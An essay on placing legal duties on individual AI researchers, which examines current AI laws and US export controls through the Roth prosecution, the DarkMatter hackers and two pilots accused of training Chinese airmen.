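# Regulating the Services of Individual AI Researchers and Engineers

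## What it means to regulate a researcher's services

Regulating the services of AI researchers and engineers means placing legal or professional duties on the individuals who design and train AI systems, as distinct from the companies that employ them, the chips they use and the models they produce. Such a personal duty binds individuals for their own work, whoever employs them. A surgeon who operates drunk, for example, answers to a medical board, whichever hospital employs them. AI researchers have very few duties like that, at least regarding the dangers of their work. People interested in giving them such duties fear that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and doubt that rules on companies and hardware will prevent it.

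Building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its day, takes computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms, and people who know how to put them together. A government can act on any of these, and its choice matters a good deal.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has worked out a training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the chips. She can use it at work, teach it, publish it, or take it to a new employer.

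Rules on chips do not directly regulate any of this. Governments like to regulate chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and test for speed, the data centres that house them are hard to hide, and only a handful of firms can make the best ones. But these rules work by limiting how much computation someone can get, and the engineer's method lets anyone who uses it do more within that limit. If export limits have left a foreign laboratory with a tenth of the chips it needs for a model, she could make those chips sufficient by teaching it her method.

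Rules on models have a different gap. A duty to test a system before release applies only once a system exists, so it doesn't cover a lecture or a paper.

A rule that binds a researcher's company covers her work there fairly well, because the company decides which training runs go ahead, keeps the records and has the money to pay a fine. The company can also bind her to secrecy by contract, though it remains free to disclose its own secrets. When she leaves for a start-up too small to fall under the statute, or for a laboratory abroad, her old employer's safety duties no longer cover her work.

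A personal duty applies to a researcher in any role. If the law forbids her to help anyone train a certain class of system without a licence, she is bound whether she helps as an employee, a consultant or a visiting lecturer. She also bears the penalty herself and may lose her career or her liberty, whereas a corporate fine is paid from shareholders' money. Once she has published a method, however, a personal duty cannot withdraw it from her readers, who may be under no duty themselves.

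### Whom current AI law binds

Almost all AI laws now in force, and the voluntary commitments around them, apply to firms. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, and deployers, who use them professionally. An individual can be either, so a lone programmer who sells an AI product is a provider, but a salaried engineer's employer is the provider of the systems she builds at work. The Act also exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research and development.

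California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to "frontier developers". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes these as entities that have trained, or started to train, high-compute models. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists the duties of large frontier developers, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and sending the state summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. Under the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only a "large frontier developer" is liable, for up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The digest says the law protects employees who report a danger, and the law places no duties on the employees themselves.

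New York and Illinois also have frontier laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are things a company does. California comes closest to imposing a personal duty in its law on AI auditors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a state registry, starting in 2029, for anyone who conducts AI audits, with standards of independence and reporting. The state does not register people who build AI systems, and developers will still be free not to hire an auditor.

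The newest federal document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers places a duty on individual researchers, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported, and its text leaves room for future laws without describing any. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that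 each company had agreed, still voluntarily, to form its safety team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

### The case for a lever on people, and the first objections

The argument for going further starts from the scarcity of people who can improve the methods behind frontier models. Those methods have also become harder to learn from outside. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that companies increasingly leave such insights unpublished for commercial reasons. Unpublished know-how moves mainly with the people who have it, and AI staff change employers. A rule that applies to one firm at a time will tend to stop covering that know-how when they leave.

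Chip controls also have the weakness that the engineer's method exposed. Barnett and Scher argue that if algorithms keep improving, more and more of the world's existing hardware will be enough for dangerous work. They are not certain this will happen, because good ideas may get harder to find, and a long stretch of private research could leave public knowledge too far behind for outsiders to catch up. But someone who tries to slow dangerous development by controlling only chips is relying on those things happening.

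Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. Their paper lists about 400 open research questions. Under a heading on levers other than compute and security, they call human expertise "a critical node" and count it among the neglected levers. They suggest studying immigration rules that would draw experts to cooperating countries, ways of monitoring experts that preserve their privacy, and the precedent of former Soviet scientists who received incentives to stay out of nuclear work.

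A few lines later, though, they ask whether human experts are a key node at all, and raise the possibility that AI will by then have made them largely obsolete. They don't pursue the question or estimate how useful it would be to regulate researchers. The possibility of obsolescence is serious, because a duty on researchers constrains AI development only for as long as that development needs researchers.

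Nobody can measure a researcher's talent the way an inspector measures a chip's speed. A regulator can set a threshold for chips in operations per second. Citation counts are about the best equivalent for researchers, but they vary by field and favour older researchers. This also complicates the scarcity argument. If only a few hundred people matter, a state could more or less list them, but it would first have to identify them. If the number is really in the tens of thousands, the list is easier to draw up, for example by including everyone with a certain job, but much harder to enforce.

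People can also move out of a state's reach. A state may claim authority over its own citizens wherever they live, as the United States does, but it has little power over a foreign researcher who goes home.

Researchers also have rights. Monitoring a person's conversations, reading, teaching and choice of colleagues raises many more privacy questions than monitoring a data centre, and liberal states have mostly limited themselves to gentler ways of steering talent, such as research funding and visas.

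The hardest objection to answer may be that employers direct the work. The engineer does not own the chips and did not decide to train the model. If she refuses a task, her manager can give it to someone else, and punishing her would not stop the project. This is a good reason not to rely on personal duties alone, but a weaker reason to have none, because an employee who refuses can cite a legal duty, and so can the colleague who is given the task next. Refusal has sometimes worked even without such a duty. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested.

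### The vocabulary of export control

American export law is the most developed body of rules on what a skilled person may do for someone else. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, information or help may go to foreigners. A company needs a licence to ship a missile guidance unit abroad, and an engineer needs one to email the drawings to a foreigner.

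The United States has two main sets of these rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs, cover military goods, data and services. A "defense service" is help or training given to a foreign person in designing, making or using a military item, even when the helper draws only on what she knows. According to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American who used an AI system to help a foreigner develop a better weapon would need authorisation, even if the AI itself were free of controls.

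The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and technology with both civil and military uses. They apply, for example, to a firm that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in China.

Some of the rules apply to "US persons". Under the EAR, the term covers US citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees wherever they are, organisations formed under US law, and anyone in the United States. A green-card holder working in Singapore is a US person, and so is a French engineer during a week's visit to California. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons may "support", which includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist a prohibited end use, such as making a biological weapon.

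A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which legally counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian colleague who is in California on a work visa, the law treats her as having exported them to Iran.

The fundamental research exclusion, by contrast, frees research from export control if the researchers intend to publish the results openly and have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A university group developing the new training method for a conference paper can discuss it with foreign students without a licence, but a company that keeps the same method secret cannot rely on the exclusion.

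Open science is not entirely safe from export law. CSET's analysts stress that the rules on US persons apply even when everything the person uses is published or comes from fundamental research, because the rules cover what the person does. This is the clearest case in existing law of controls on people reaching activity that controls on items cannot. Controls on people also don't require officials to define the technology involved. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Commerce Department to restrict US persons' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service", and the same analysts see that power as an option where nobody can write a clear technical threshold for dangerous AI.

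Less of this applies to the engineer than one might expect. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that controlled "technology" can include technical assistance as well as documents, but only where it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its controlled performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that in most cases they fail that test, and a general training method probably fails it too. According to CSET, export law also leaves out activity that happens entirely within the United States and involves no foreign persons. If the engineer uses her method in San Francisco, with American colleagues, to train a model, she has exported nothing, however dangerous the model is. Export law offers worked examples of how a state can restrict the use of a person's skills, but as it stands it does not control dangerous AI development at home.

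### Five questions

Export prosecutions, professional licences and draft treaties look so unlike one another that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions. These five bring out most of what matters:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. What act does it forbid?
3. How do the authorities discover a breach?
4. What must they prove?
5. How do people respond?

A rule can bind people by their nationality, location, job or licence, and each basis leaves different people uncovered. A duty on US persons would still apply to an American engineer who moved to Singapore, but a duty on licensed engineers would lapse there unless Singapore recognised the licence.

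A rule must describe the forbidden act in terms a researcher can apply in her daily work. "Do not assist in making a nerve agent" is fairly clear, but "Do not advance dangerous AI" is unclear because the same method may improve both a medical model and a weapon.

Skills differ from goods most in how hard it is to detect violations, because a conversation doesn't pass through customs. SIPRI points out that intangible transfers are far less visible to export authorities, who have to rely on investigations and on audits that use digital forensics. Much therefore depends on whether the forbidden act leaves evidence, such as a payment, a visa application, a file on a laptop or testimony from an unhappy colleague.

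Proving a violation depends largely on the person's state of mind. According to CSET's analysts, "knowledge" under the EAR's rules on weapons uses includes awareness of a high probability, and someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts counts as knowing them. The Commerce Department can also remove doubt in advance by informing a particular person that a particular activity needs a licence. In criminal cases, prosecutors must go further and show wilfulness, roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. This is difficult in AI, where, according to SIPRI, some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

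Researchers and engineers may comply with a regulation, but they may also emigrate, change fields, stop talking to foreign colleagues, or continue their work in secret. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment or cannot tell what is forbidden. For example, an engineer may drop a lawful safety project because it looks too much like forbidden work, and her decision will not appear in any enforcement record.

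## The professor imprisoned over his graduate students: United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to federal prison in January 2012 for letting two foreign graduate students work on an Air Force project and taking some of its data to China. Prosecutors never charged him with spying or selling anything. *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012) reported that Roth was then the only university professor or administrator the government had ever prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR.

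### The project and the students

Roth studied plasma, the glowing ionised gas in lightning and fluorescent lamps. In the 1990s he, his student Daniel Sherman and a NASA scientist developed the plasma actuator, an electrical device that can steer the air flowing over a wing. In 2000 Sherman and two other Tennessee scientists founded Atmospheric Glow Technologies (AGT), which licensed Roth's inventions. Roth owned between 3 and 5 percent of the company but had no say in running it. Its managers banned him from the premises because they feared he would reveal its research in his lectures.

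The Air Force hoped that actuators could replace the cumbersome mechanical flaps on small drones. In May 2004 it hired AGT to design the actuators, with Roth as a consultant. In April 2005 it awarded the company $749,751 for Phase II, to test them in a wind tunnel and then on a non-military aircraft. AGT, which Roth partly owned, subcontracted work worth $73,000 a year to his university laboratory.

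The money was coded 6.2, the Pentagon's budget code for applied research. *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*, a set of slides on the case by Will Mackie, one of the prosecutors, explains that basic research, coded 6.1, has no specific application in mind, while 6.2 research serves a recognised national security need and is subject to export controls. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), Sherman told Roth in 2004 where the money came from, and Roth understood that this meant export controls applied. That October he wrote in his own project plan that the work would be export controlled, and in April 2005 he signed a subcontract with a clause on "Export-Controlled Data Restrictions".

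Roth still wanted Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student, on the project. Sherman objected, and they compromised. Dai would do basic research in the university laboratory, while Truman Bonds, an American student, would do the sensitive testing at AGT and keep that data from Dai. Work began in May 2005, and this separation lasted about two months. In July, with Roth's and Sherman's approval, Bonds began emailing Dai his weekly reports because neither half of the project could proceed without the other. That autumn AGT also installed a "Force Stand" in Roth's laboratory, a device it had built to measure the small forces that actuators produce, and Dai used it routinely.

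### The warnings and the trip to China

By the spring of 2006, Dai was about to graduate, and Roth proposed replacing him with Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student. AGT refused. Roth complained to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, that the company was telling him how to run his lab. He argued that an Iranian should be no problem because a Chinese student had already worked on the project for a year.

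That was how the university found out. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in its *Government's Trial Brief*, Witherspoon emailed Roth on 8 May to say that Phase II was export controlled. She pasted in the clause and warned him not to disclose anything about Phase II on his upcoming lecture tour of China. On 11 May she phoned to say that the State Department had told her China and Iran were both prohibited countries. On 12 May AGT's managers gave him the same warning about the trip.

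Roth left within days. He carried a printed weekly report, more project reports on a thumb drive, and a laptop holding an AGT proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing. He never opened the electronic files in China, but he asked Dai to send him a draft paper containing Phase II data. His own email was not working there, so Dai sent the draft to the account of a professor at Fudan University. When customs officers searched Roth in Detroit on his way home, they found a copy of Witherspoon's email among his papers.

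The authorities learned of Roth's violations from his own university rather than through an inspection or an intercepted message, which makes his case an unusual one for anybody designing a system to detect violations. Roth had asked the compliance office for permission to add a second foreign student, and the university then reported the matter to the FBI, customs and the State Department. If he had let Dai graduate without making that request, the authorities might never have found out. Once they investigated, they had plenty of evidence, because the project ran on weekly reports and email. The FBI also sent Dai to talk to Roth with a hidden recorder, but the attempt failed. When Dai said he was worried about testifying, Roth encouraged him to tell the truth.

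### The conviction and the count of counts

On 3 September 2008, a jury convicted Roth on seventeen counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of violating the Arms Export Control Act and one of wire fraud, for depriving the university of his honest services. The Justice Department's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations* (2008) and the Sixth Circuit both list these counts. Fox News' *Tennessee Professor Guilty of Passing Sensitive Data to Foreign Students* gave eighteen, and other outlets repeated that number. The extra count probably comes from the indictment's numbering. In the trial brief, the conspiracy is Count 1 and the fifteen exports are Counts 3 to 17, so the wire fraud would naturally have been Count 18, though the brief also labels it Count 17.

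Kidwell, in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, calls Roth's conviction the first for a deemed export. The court sentenced Roth to 48 months in prison in July 2009, but he remained free while he appealed. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court (2011) declined to hear the case that October. Roth was released in February 2015.

Sherman pleaded guilty to conspiracy and testified against Roth, his former teacher, but was still sentenced to 14 months in prison. AGT, by then bankrupt, pleaded guilty to ten export counts. Prosecutors did not charge either student. They also did not charge the university, on the ground that it had not known what Roth was doing and had reported him when it found out.

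According to Golden, representatives of more than 75 universities attended government presentations about the case, and the University of Arizona included it in a compulsory online course. Thomas Corke, who directed a flow physics center at Notre Dame, was turning down applicants from the Middle East because getting licenses for them or keeping them away from restricted research was "just too difficult". The University of Tennessee's lawyers had 200 cubic feet of Roth's office library shredded. These are anecdotes, and systematic evidence on how scientists change their behaviour comes from later prosecutions.

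### What made his help a "defense service"

*§ 120.32 Defense service* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of the regulation, lists three kinds of defense service. The first is "the furnishing of assistance (including training) to foreign persons", in the United States or abroad, with activities such as designing, developing, making, testing, repairing or using defense articles. The second is giving foreign persons controlled technical data. The third is military training of foreign forces, whether through formal instruction, correspondence courses or advice.

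A defense article is anything on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of military items, including technical data about those items. Technical data means information required to design, develop, produce, test or modify them.

Prosecutors divided Roth's conduct into fifteen exports. Their documents number the counts a little inconsistently, but the acts add up:

| What Roth did or allowed | Counts | How the rules classed it |
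|---|---|---|
| Dai received six weekly reports | 6 | Giving technical data to a foreign person |
| Dai received two quarterly reports | 2 | Giving technical data to a foreign person |
| Dai used the Force Stand under Roth's supervision, and Nourgostar was shown how it worked | 2 | Assistance to a foreign person: a defense service even without a document changing hands |
| Roth carried three documents to China | 3 | Taking technical data out of the country: an export, but no service to anyone |
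| Dai emailed the draft paper to China at Roth's request | 1 | Sending technical data abroad |
| Roth emailed the paper to Nourgostar in 2007 | 1 | Giving technical data to a foreign person |

The two Force Stand counts are the closest to ordinary academic life. Roth supervised a student working with laboratory equipment and gave another student a tour. These counts are also the most relevant to regulating skill, because the offence was the help he gave. But even they involved a controlled object, and most of the other counts concern documents.

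The assistance clause covers more than the conduct in Roth's case. Brown University's *Defense Services*, a guidance page for its faculty, warns that training a foreign military unit can be a defense service even when the training uses public-domain information, including the results of fundamental research. Prosecutors have since pursued that kind of liability against Americans who went to work for foreign states.

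The wording has barely changed since Roth's trial. The State Department renumbered the section when it reorganised ITAR in 2022. In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed a substantive revision, which would have covered some intelligence assistance with no direct link to a defense article. According to the National Law Review, the proposal also added "consulting" to the definition and dropped the technical-data clause. The old text was still in force on 8 June 2026. PRIA's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* lists a wider review of the Munitions List and related definitions, open for comment until 30 November 2026. Policy now seems to be moving towards looser controls. The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reported on 3 December that the department was pushing to exempt low-sensitivity items from case-by-case licensing.

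### When does early research become controlled?

Roth argued on appeal that his data could not yet be defense articles. Phase II called for tests on a commercially available aircraft, which is not on the Munitions List, and he had left the project before anyone put an actuator on any aircraft.

The judges disagreed. Technical data includes information required for "design" and "development", so they reasoned that the rule must cover a project from its early stages. The final goal of Phase II was to put actuators on military drones, and Roth admitted that the data and the Force Stand were meant for eventual military use. Because the work was intended for a military drone, the rule covered even the first bench measurements.

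This rule is workable where somebody has written down the final goal, but much less clear where nobody has. In a long comment on *Sixth Circuit Dismisses Professor Roth's Appeal* (Burns, 2011), a reader who identified himself as Sherman asked when the government gets to call a new idea a military one, given that all new technologies are eventually considered for military use. By his account, Roth's plasma work began in the late 1980s with Air Force 6.1 money for research on aircraft stealth. Sherman said that he had published the actuator designs in a 1998 master's thesis and that laboratories in several countries were using the same design. He added that the technology in the Force Stand had been in textbooks for a decade or so, and that an ordinary laboratory digital scale later gave him better resolution.

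Sherman had an incentive to play down the secrets, but his account of the history fits the rest of the record. Golden reports that at least half a dozen countries were researching actuators, that the Russians had put one on a glider, and that the arms regulations did not mention actuators by name. In 2004 the same physics became part of a project with a military aim, under a contract that restricted who could see the results, but it did not become more dangerous.

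Those restrictions also defeated Roth's claim that he was doing open, publishable science, because they took the project outside the fundamental research exclusion. Another professor with unrestricted funding could have had Dai work on nearly the same experiment that year and published the results.

Another commenter on Burns's post, evidently from the defence industry, complained that the court never worked through the factors ITAR sets out for deciding whether an item is military, because neither side had raised them. The criticism seems fair. Roth's case settles that early work can be controlled, but a researcher with a less obvious project can learn little from it about whether hers is.

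### What Roth had to know

The Arms Export Control Act punishes only those who violate it "willfully". Roth asked the trial judge to tell the jury that this meant knowing that the items were on the Munitions List. The judge refused, and the Sixth Circuit agreed with him, holding that a defendant need only know that his conduct is unlawful.

The Sixth Circuit relied on *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an unlicensed gun dealer who knew his dealing was illegal but may not have known which law he was breaking. The Supreme Court has required prosecutors to prove more in tax and banking cases, where the rules are so technical that an innocent person could break them unknowingly. The Sixth Circuit thought this danger was absent in Roth's case because only educated people with unusual access to military technology can export it. Burns's industry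 commenter found this hard to accept, since thousands of compliance staff struggle with the classifications every day.

The standard still protects an honest mistake. The trial judge told the jurors that someone with a "good faith belief that the conduct was lawful" did not act wilfully. Roth testified that he thought he had broken no law, and the jurors would have had to acquit him if they had believed him. But they had seen his project plan, his signature, his note that "this is 6.2 money" and Witherspoon's email. He had told the FBI that university policy against discrimination would override export controls, which suggests that he knew the controls applied and thought they shouldn't.

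A jury can also infer knowledge. Roth said he could not have known what was in the DARPA proposal because he had never opened the file. The court answered that he had discussed the Boeing material with Sherman and knew it was controlled, which was enough for a jury to infer that he knew.

The Seventh Circuit took a stricter view in *USA v. Doli Pulungan* (2009). Pulungan tried to ship 100 riflescopes to Indonesia by way of Saudi Arabia. He hid the destination because he believed the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia, but it had lifted the embargo two years earlier. The scopes needed a licence if they were "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had concluded that they were, but had told only the manufacturer, and its witness would not tell the jury what the specifications were.

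The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction. The government had to prove that Pulungan knew both that the scopes were defense articles and that exporting them required a licence, and it had proved neither. He did think he was breaking the law, but the rule he had in mind no longer existed. Chief Judge Easterbrook also objected to a classification that an official keeps in a desk drawer until trial, calling it a tactic "usually associated with totalitarian régimes".

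*Pulungan* is weaker authority than it looks, because the government had conceded the stricter standard and the court expressly declined to decide whether that was correct. When Roth asked the Supreme Court to take his case, the Solicitor General told the justices there was no conflict to resolve. According to the trade newsletter WTTL (2011), the brief distinguished Roth from Pulungan because Roth "was repeatedly warned". An Eighth Circuit decision from 1987 also seems to require knowledge of the list, but most courts have agreed with the Sixth Circuit. The Fourth Circuit did so again in 2014, in a case about ammunition that Davis and McVey (2014) describe in *Fourth Circuit Holds That Defendant Can Be Guilty of Criminal Violation*.

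The two standards could lead to different verdicts for someone who strongly suspects that she is breaking some rule but does not know which. She would be acquitted under *Pulungan*, while under *Roth* the outcome probably depends on how closely a court requires her suspicion to match the actual law. The Sixth Circuit did not need to decide that question because Roth had been warned about the exact rule he broke.

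### A contract, a list entry and a warning

Roth could tell what the law prohibited because his contract had a military purpose, a published list had an entry covering his work, and someone whose job was to warn him had done so. A researcher who works on general-purpose machine learning would usually have none of these signs.

Military funding is common in her field. According to Mackie's slides, which cite Pentagon figures, the Defense Department directly or indirectly funded 41 percent of university computer science research in 2008. But such funding would put her in Roth's position only if her contract were for a project with a military purpose and restrictions on its results. An engineer at an AI company who adapts a model for a weapons programme may well meet both conditions. A colleague who works out how to train every model with a tenth of the chips meets neither, even if the weapons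 programme later benefits more from the training method than from the adaptation.

The list entry is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the Munitions List did not name plasma actuators either. It covered parts and equipment "specifically designed or modified" for military drones, and the contract showed that the actuators were. A general training method is not specifically designed for anything on the list. But the list does cover certain intelligence-analytics software, which the State Department (2026) acted to keep there in August 2026 after finding that exporters might read a revised entry as excluding it. Someone who builds such software with a language model in it would have reason to consult a lawyer.

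A warning is the easiest of the three to supply. Any company could send its staff an email like Witherspoon's, and so could the Commerce Department, under its power to inform individuals. But Witherspoon had a clause to quote in hers. If a colleague tells an AI researcher that her work is reckless, she learns about the risk but not the law, and she could not be convicted on the basis of that warning. Pulungan was quite sure he was doing something illegal, and that belief was not enough to convict him.

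A legislature could fill the gaps by defining a controlled project, such as any effort to train a system using more than a stated amount of computing power. It could then apply the Sixth Circuit's reasoning so that the duty covers the early research as well as the final training run. Officials would not have to classify each algorithm. Everyone on the project would know they were on it, and an annual notice would meet the wilfulness requirement.

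I expect such a rule would work tolerably for people inside a large, declared project and badly for everyone else. A drone's buyer writes down its purpose in advance, but nobody writes down that a system is meant to escape human control, so a rule based on the project's aim would miss that danger unless it used a proxy such as computing power. The most useful methods may also come from small experiments that belong to no controlled project, or to all of them. If the law also covered those experiments, on the theory that they would eventually contribute to a dangerous system, Sherman's question about when an idea becomes military would arise again for most of machine learning.

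Sherman advised other researchers to get a written statement from their supervisor that the work is not subject to export rules, and that the supervisor takes responsibility if it is. If the supervisor won't sign, he wrote, they should quit, or at least work on something else.

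## Hackers, pilots and a nuclear engineer who worked for foreign states

Most of the counts against Roth concerned documents, but American prosecutors have also pursued people who mainly sold their skills. Three former intelligence and military staff ran hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates, two former fighter pilots allegedly trained Chinese airmen, and a nuclear engineer hired American experts for a Chinese reactor company. The hackers and the engineer admitted their conduct, while both pilots deny the charges.

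### The UAE's American hackers

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke left US government service and joined CyberPoint, an American company that supplied hacking services to the UAE government. This work, known in the trade as computer network exploitation, means breaking into phones, computers and online accounts and copying what is on them. CyberPoint could do it lawfully because it had State Department approval. *US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the conditions of that approval. For example, the company could not target Americans, and it needed US approval before releasing any presentation on hacking or code-breaking.

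In late 2015 the UAE began moving its contracts to DarkMatter, a local competitor. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* to Baier, which sets out the civil case against him, DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise and got more partly by hiring CyberPoint's American managers at higher pay. They kept working in the same building, at the same terminals. Baier's job stayed much the same under his new employer, but the approval belonged to CyberPoint.

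CyberPoint's staff and lawyers had told him he would need his own licence, but he never applied for one. For most of the period from January 2016 to November 2019 he was the senior American in DarkMatter's hacking group, where he took orders from UAE officials, managed the staff and oversaw the building of new tools. The group bought exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other people's software, and set up servers that disguised where its attacks came from. It also built "zero-click" systems, which break into a device without its owner tapping on anything.

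The U.S. Department of State classed at least one of these systems as a defense article because its makers had specially designed it for intelligence work. Helping foreigners develop or use it was therefore a defense service.

The three men had one partial excuse, which was that for years it was unclear how an individual working for a foreign company should apply for permission. The State Department did not clarify this until January 2020, two months after the charged conduct ended. According to ArentFox Schiff, the individual sends the department a written request with a résumé, a job description and an account of any earlier work on US government programmes. The foreign employer can help with the paperwork, but the authorisation goes to the individual, who is responsible for complying with it. The excuse is weaker because none of the three asked the department, which said it would have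 refused permission for some of Baier's work anyway.

In September 2021 the men entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the defendants keep to the terms. They admitted the facts and agreed to pay $1,685,000 over three years. According to Crowell & Moring, another law firm, Baier's share was $750,000, Adams's was $600,000 and Gericke's was $335,000.

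According to ArentFox Schiff, the total penalty equalled what the men had earned in the job. That is a rather weak deterrent, because someone who gives back her earnings only when she is caught still profits on average. The limits on future work were probably harsher. The men permanently gave up their security clearances and could no longer work in computer network exploitation, provide defense services or take a job with any UAE security body. In a separate civil settlement, Baier accepted a three-year ban from all trade under ITAR, with no automatic right to return. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, although he had already admitted the same facts under oath in the criminal case.

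The operation became public in January 2019, when Reuters published an investigation that relied heavily on Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency operative who had worked for DarkMatter. Reuters also reported that the FBI was already looking into the group. The charged conduct continued for another ten months. By then the UAE had obtained data from thousands of targets around the world. It had also acquired working systems and a functioning team, which the United States could not take back through a settlement.

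### A waiting period for former spies

Congress responded in March 2022 with a law that bars people, for 30 months after they leave certain intelligence positions, from doing security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government or a company it controls. Congress later made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia. Former staff must report such work to their old agency, and a wilful violation is a crime.

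This rule is much easier to apply than the one on defense services. Prosecutors need to show only what position the person held, when she left it and whom she works for now, without having to show that a piece of software belongs on the Munitions List. The agency can also give her the rule in writing when she leaves, which settles most arguments about what she knew.

The law's main weakness is that most of its restrictions expire thirty months after someone leaves the government. The permanent ban does not cover the UAE, so a hacker who had spent three years in ordinary American jobs after leaving the government could join DarkMatter without breaking this law, though she would still need State Department permission for the work itself. After thirty months, some of her knowledge would be out of date, particularly about which software flaws remain unfixed, but her general ability to run a hacking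 team would decline much less.

### Two pilots and one recruiter

Daniel Duggan flew for the US Marines, moved to Australia in 2002 and became an Australian citizen. The United States accuses him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between November 2009 and November 2012, including in aircraft carrier takeoffs and landings. *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (Stellios, 2026) lists four charges. One conspiracy count carries up to five years in prison. The other three, two under the Arms Export Control Act and one of conspiracy to launder money, carry up to twenty years each.

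Investigators apparently came across Duggan while looking into somebody else. Noovo Info's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026) reported that emails to Su Bin, a Chinese recruiter, drew their attention. An American court convicted Su in 2016 of conspiring to hack US defence contractors. Prosecutors charged Duggan in September 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026), though WHDH, a Boston television station, dated the indictment to 2016. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, shortly after he returned from several years in China, and the charges stayed secret until after the arrest.

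Duggan has been fighting extradition ever since, and one of his arguments matters for any rule meant to apply to people abroad. Extradition treaties usually require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Some of the Australian offences the American request relied on came into force only in 2018, at least five years after the alleged training. Duggan argued that the conduct had to be criminal in both countries when it took place. Stellios, a judge of Australia's Federal Court, rejected this in April 2026. He accepted that the treaty requires dual criminality but found no requirement about timing, and the Australian statute tests the conduct against the law on the date of the extradition request. If other courts take the same view, a country that regulates its researchers early could eventually have one extradited from a country that legislates later, but only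 after that country creates a comparable crime.

On 4 December 2026 officials took Duggan from prison to Sydney airport to hand him over. A last-minute Federal Court order stopped them and barred his surrender until 11 December, when the court was due to hear the matter. Noovo Info's source said his new argument was that Australia had missed a 60-day deadline for removing him. No jury has heard the case, although the first alleged lesson was 17 years ago.

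Gerald Brown is a former US Air Force fighter pilot who later taught American pilots on an F-35 simulator. FBI agents arrested him in Indiana in February 2026. The US Department of Justice alleges that in August 2023 he began arranging a contract to train Chinese military pilots, and that he went to China that December and stayed until early February 2026 without ever getting a licence for the training. It also alleges that an associate negotiated Brown's terms with Su Bin. If so, Su recruited an American pilot after a US prison sentence of nearly four years.

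In later filings, described in *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say* (Rempfer, 2026), prosecutors allege that Brown earned $250,000 a year and worked at a large air base, teaching courses on electronic warfare and on suppressing air defences. He allegedly also collected documents in South Korea for Chinese intelligence, which is closer to ordinary spying. His messages suggest that he wanted to fly at least as much as he wanted money. "I cannot stop thinking about flying," he allegedly wrote to another of Su's pilots. A retired F-16 pilot told Rempfer that a country can watch another's air force for years and still misread it, and that an instructor who talks through the tactics and gives feedback can correct those misreadings.

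Brown pleaded not guilty, NDTV reported. His lawyers call the allegations "overwrought and salacious" and say prosecutors have misdescribed his work in China. As of May 2026, he was awaiting trial under house arrest at his sister's home in Minnesota, on a $200,000 bond.

Nobody has said publicly how the FBI first learned of Brown. But in January 2024, about a month after he reached China, a colleague whom the FBI had contacted allegedly told him to delete their messages. Agents were evidently interested in his employer by then, though they may not have known about Brown himself. They could do little while he stayed in China, but they could act once he came home, apparently to sell a condo.

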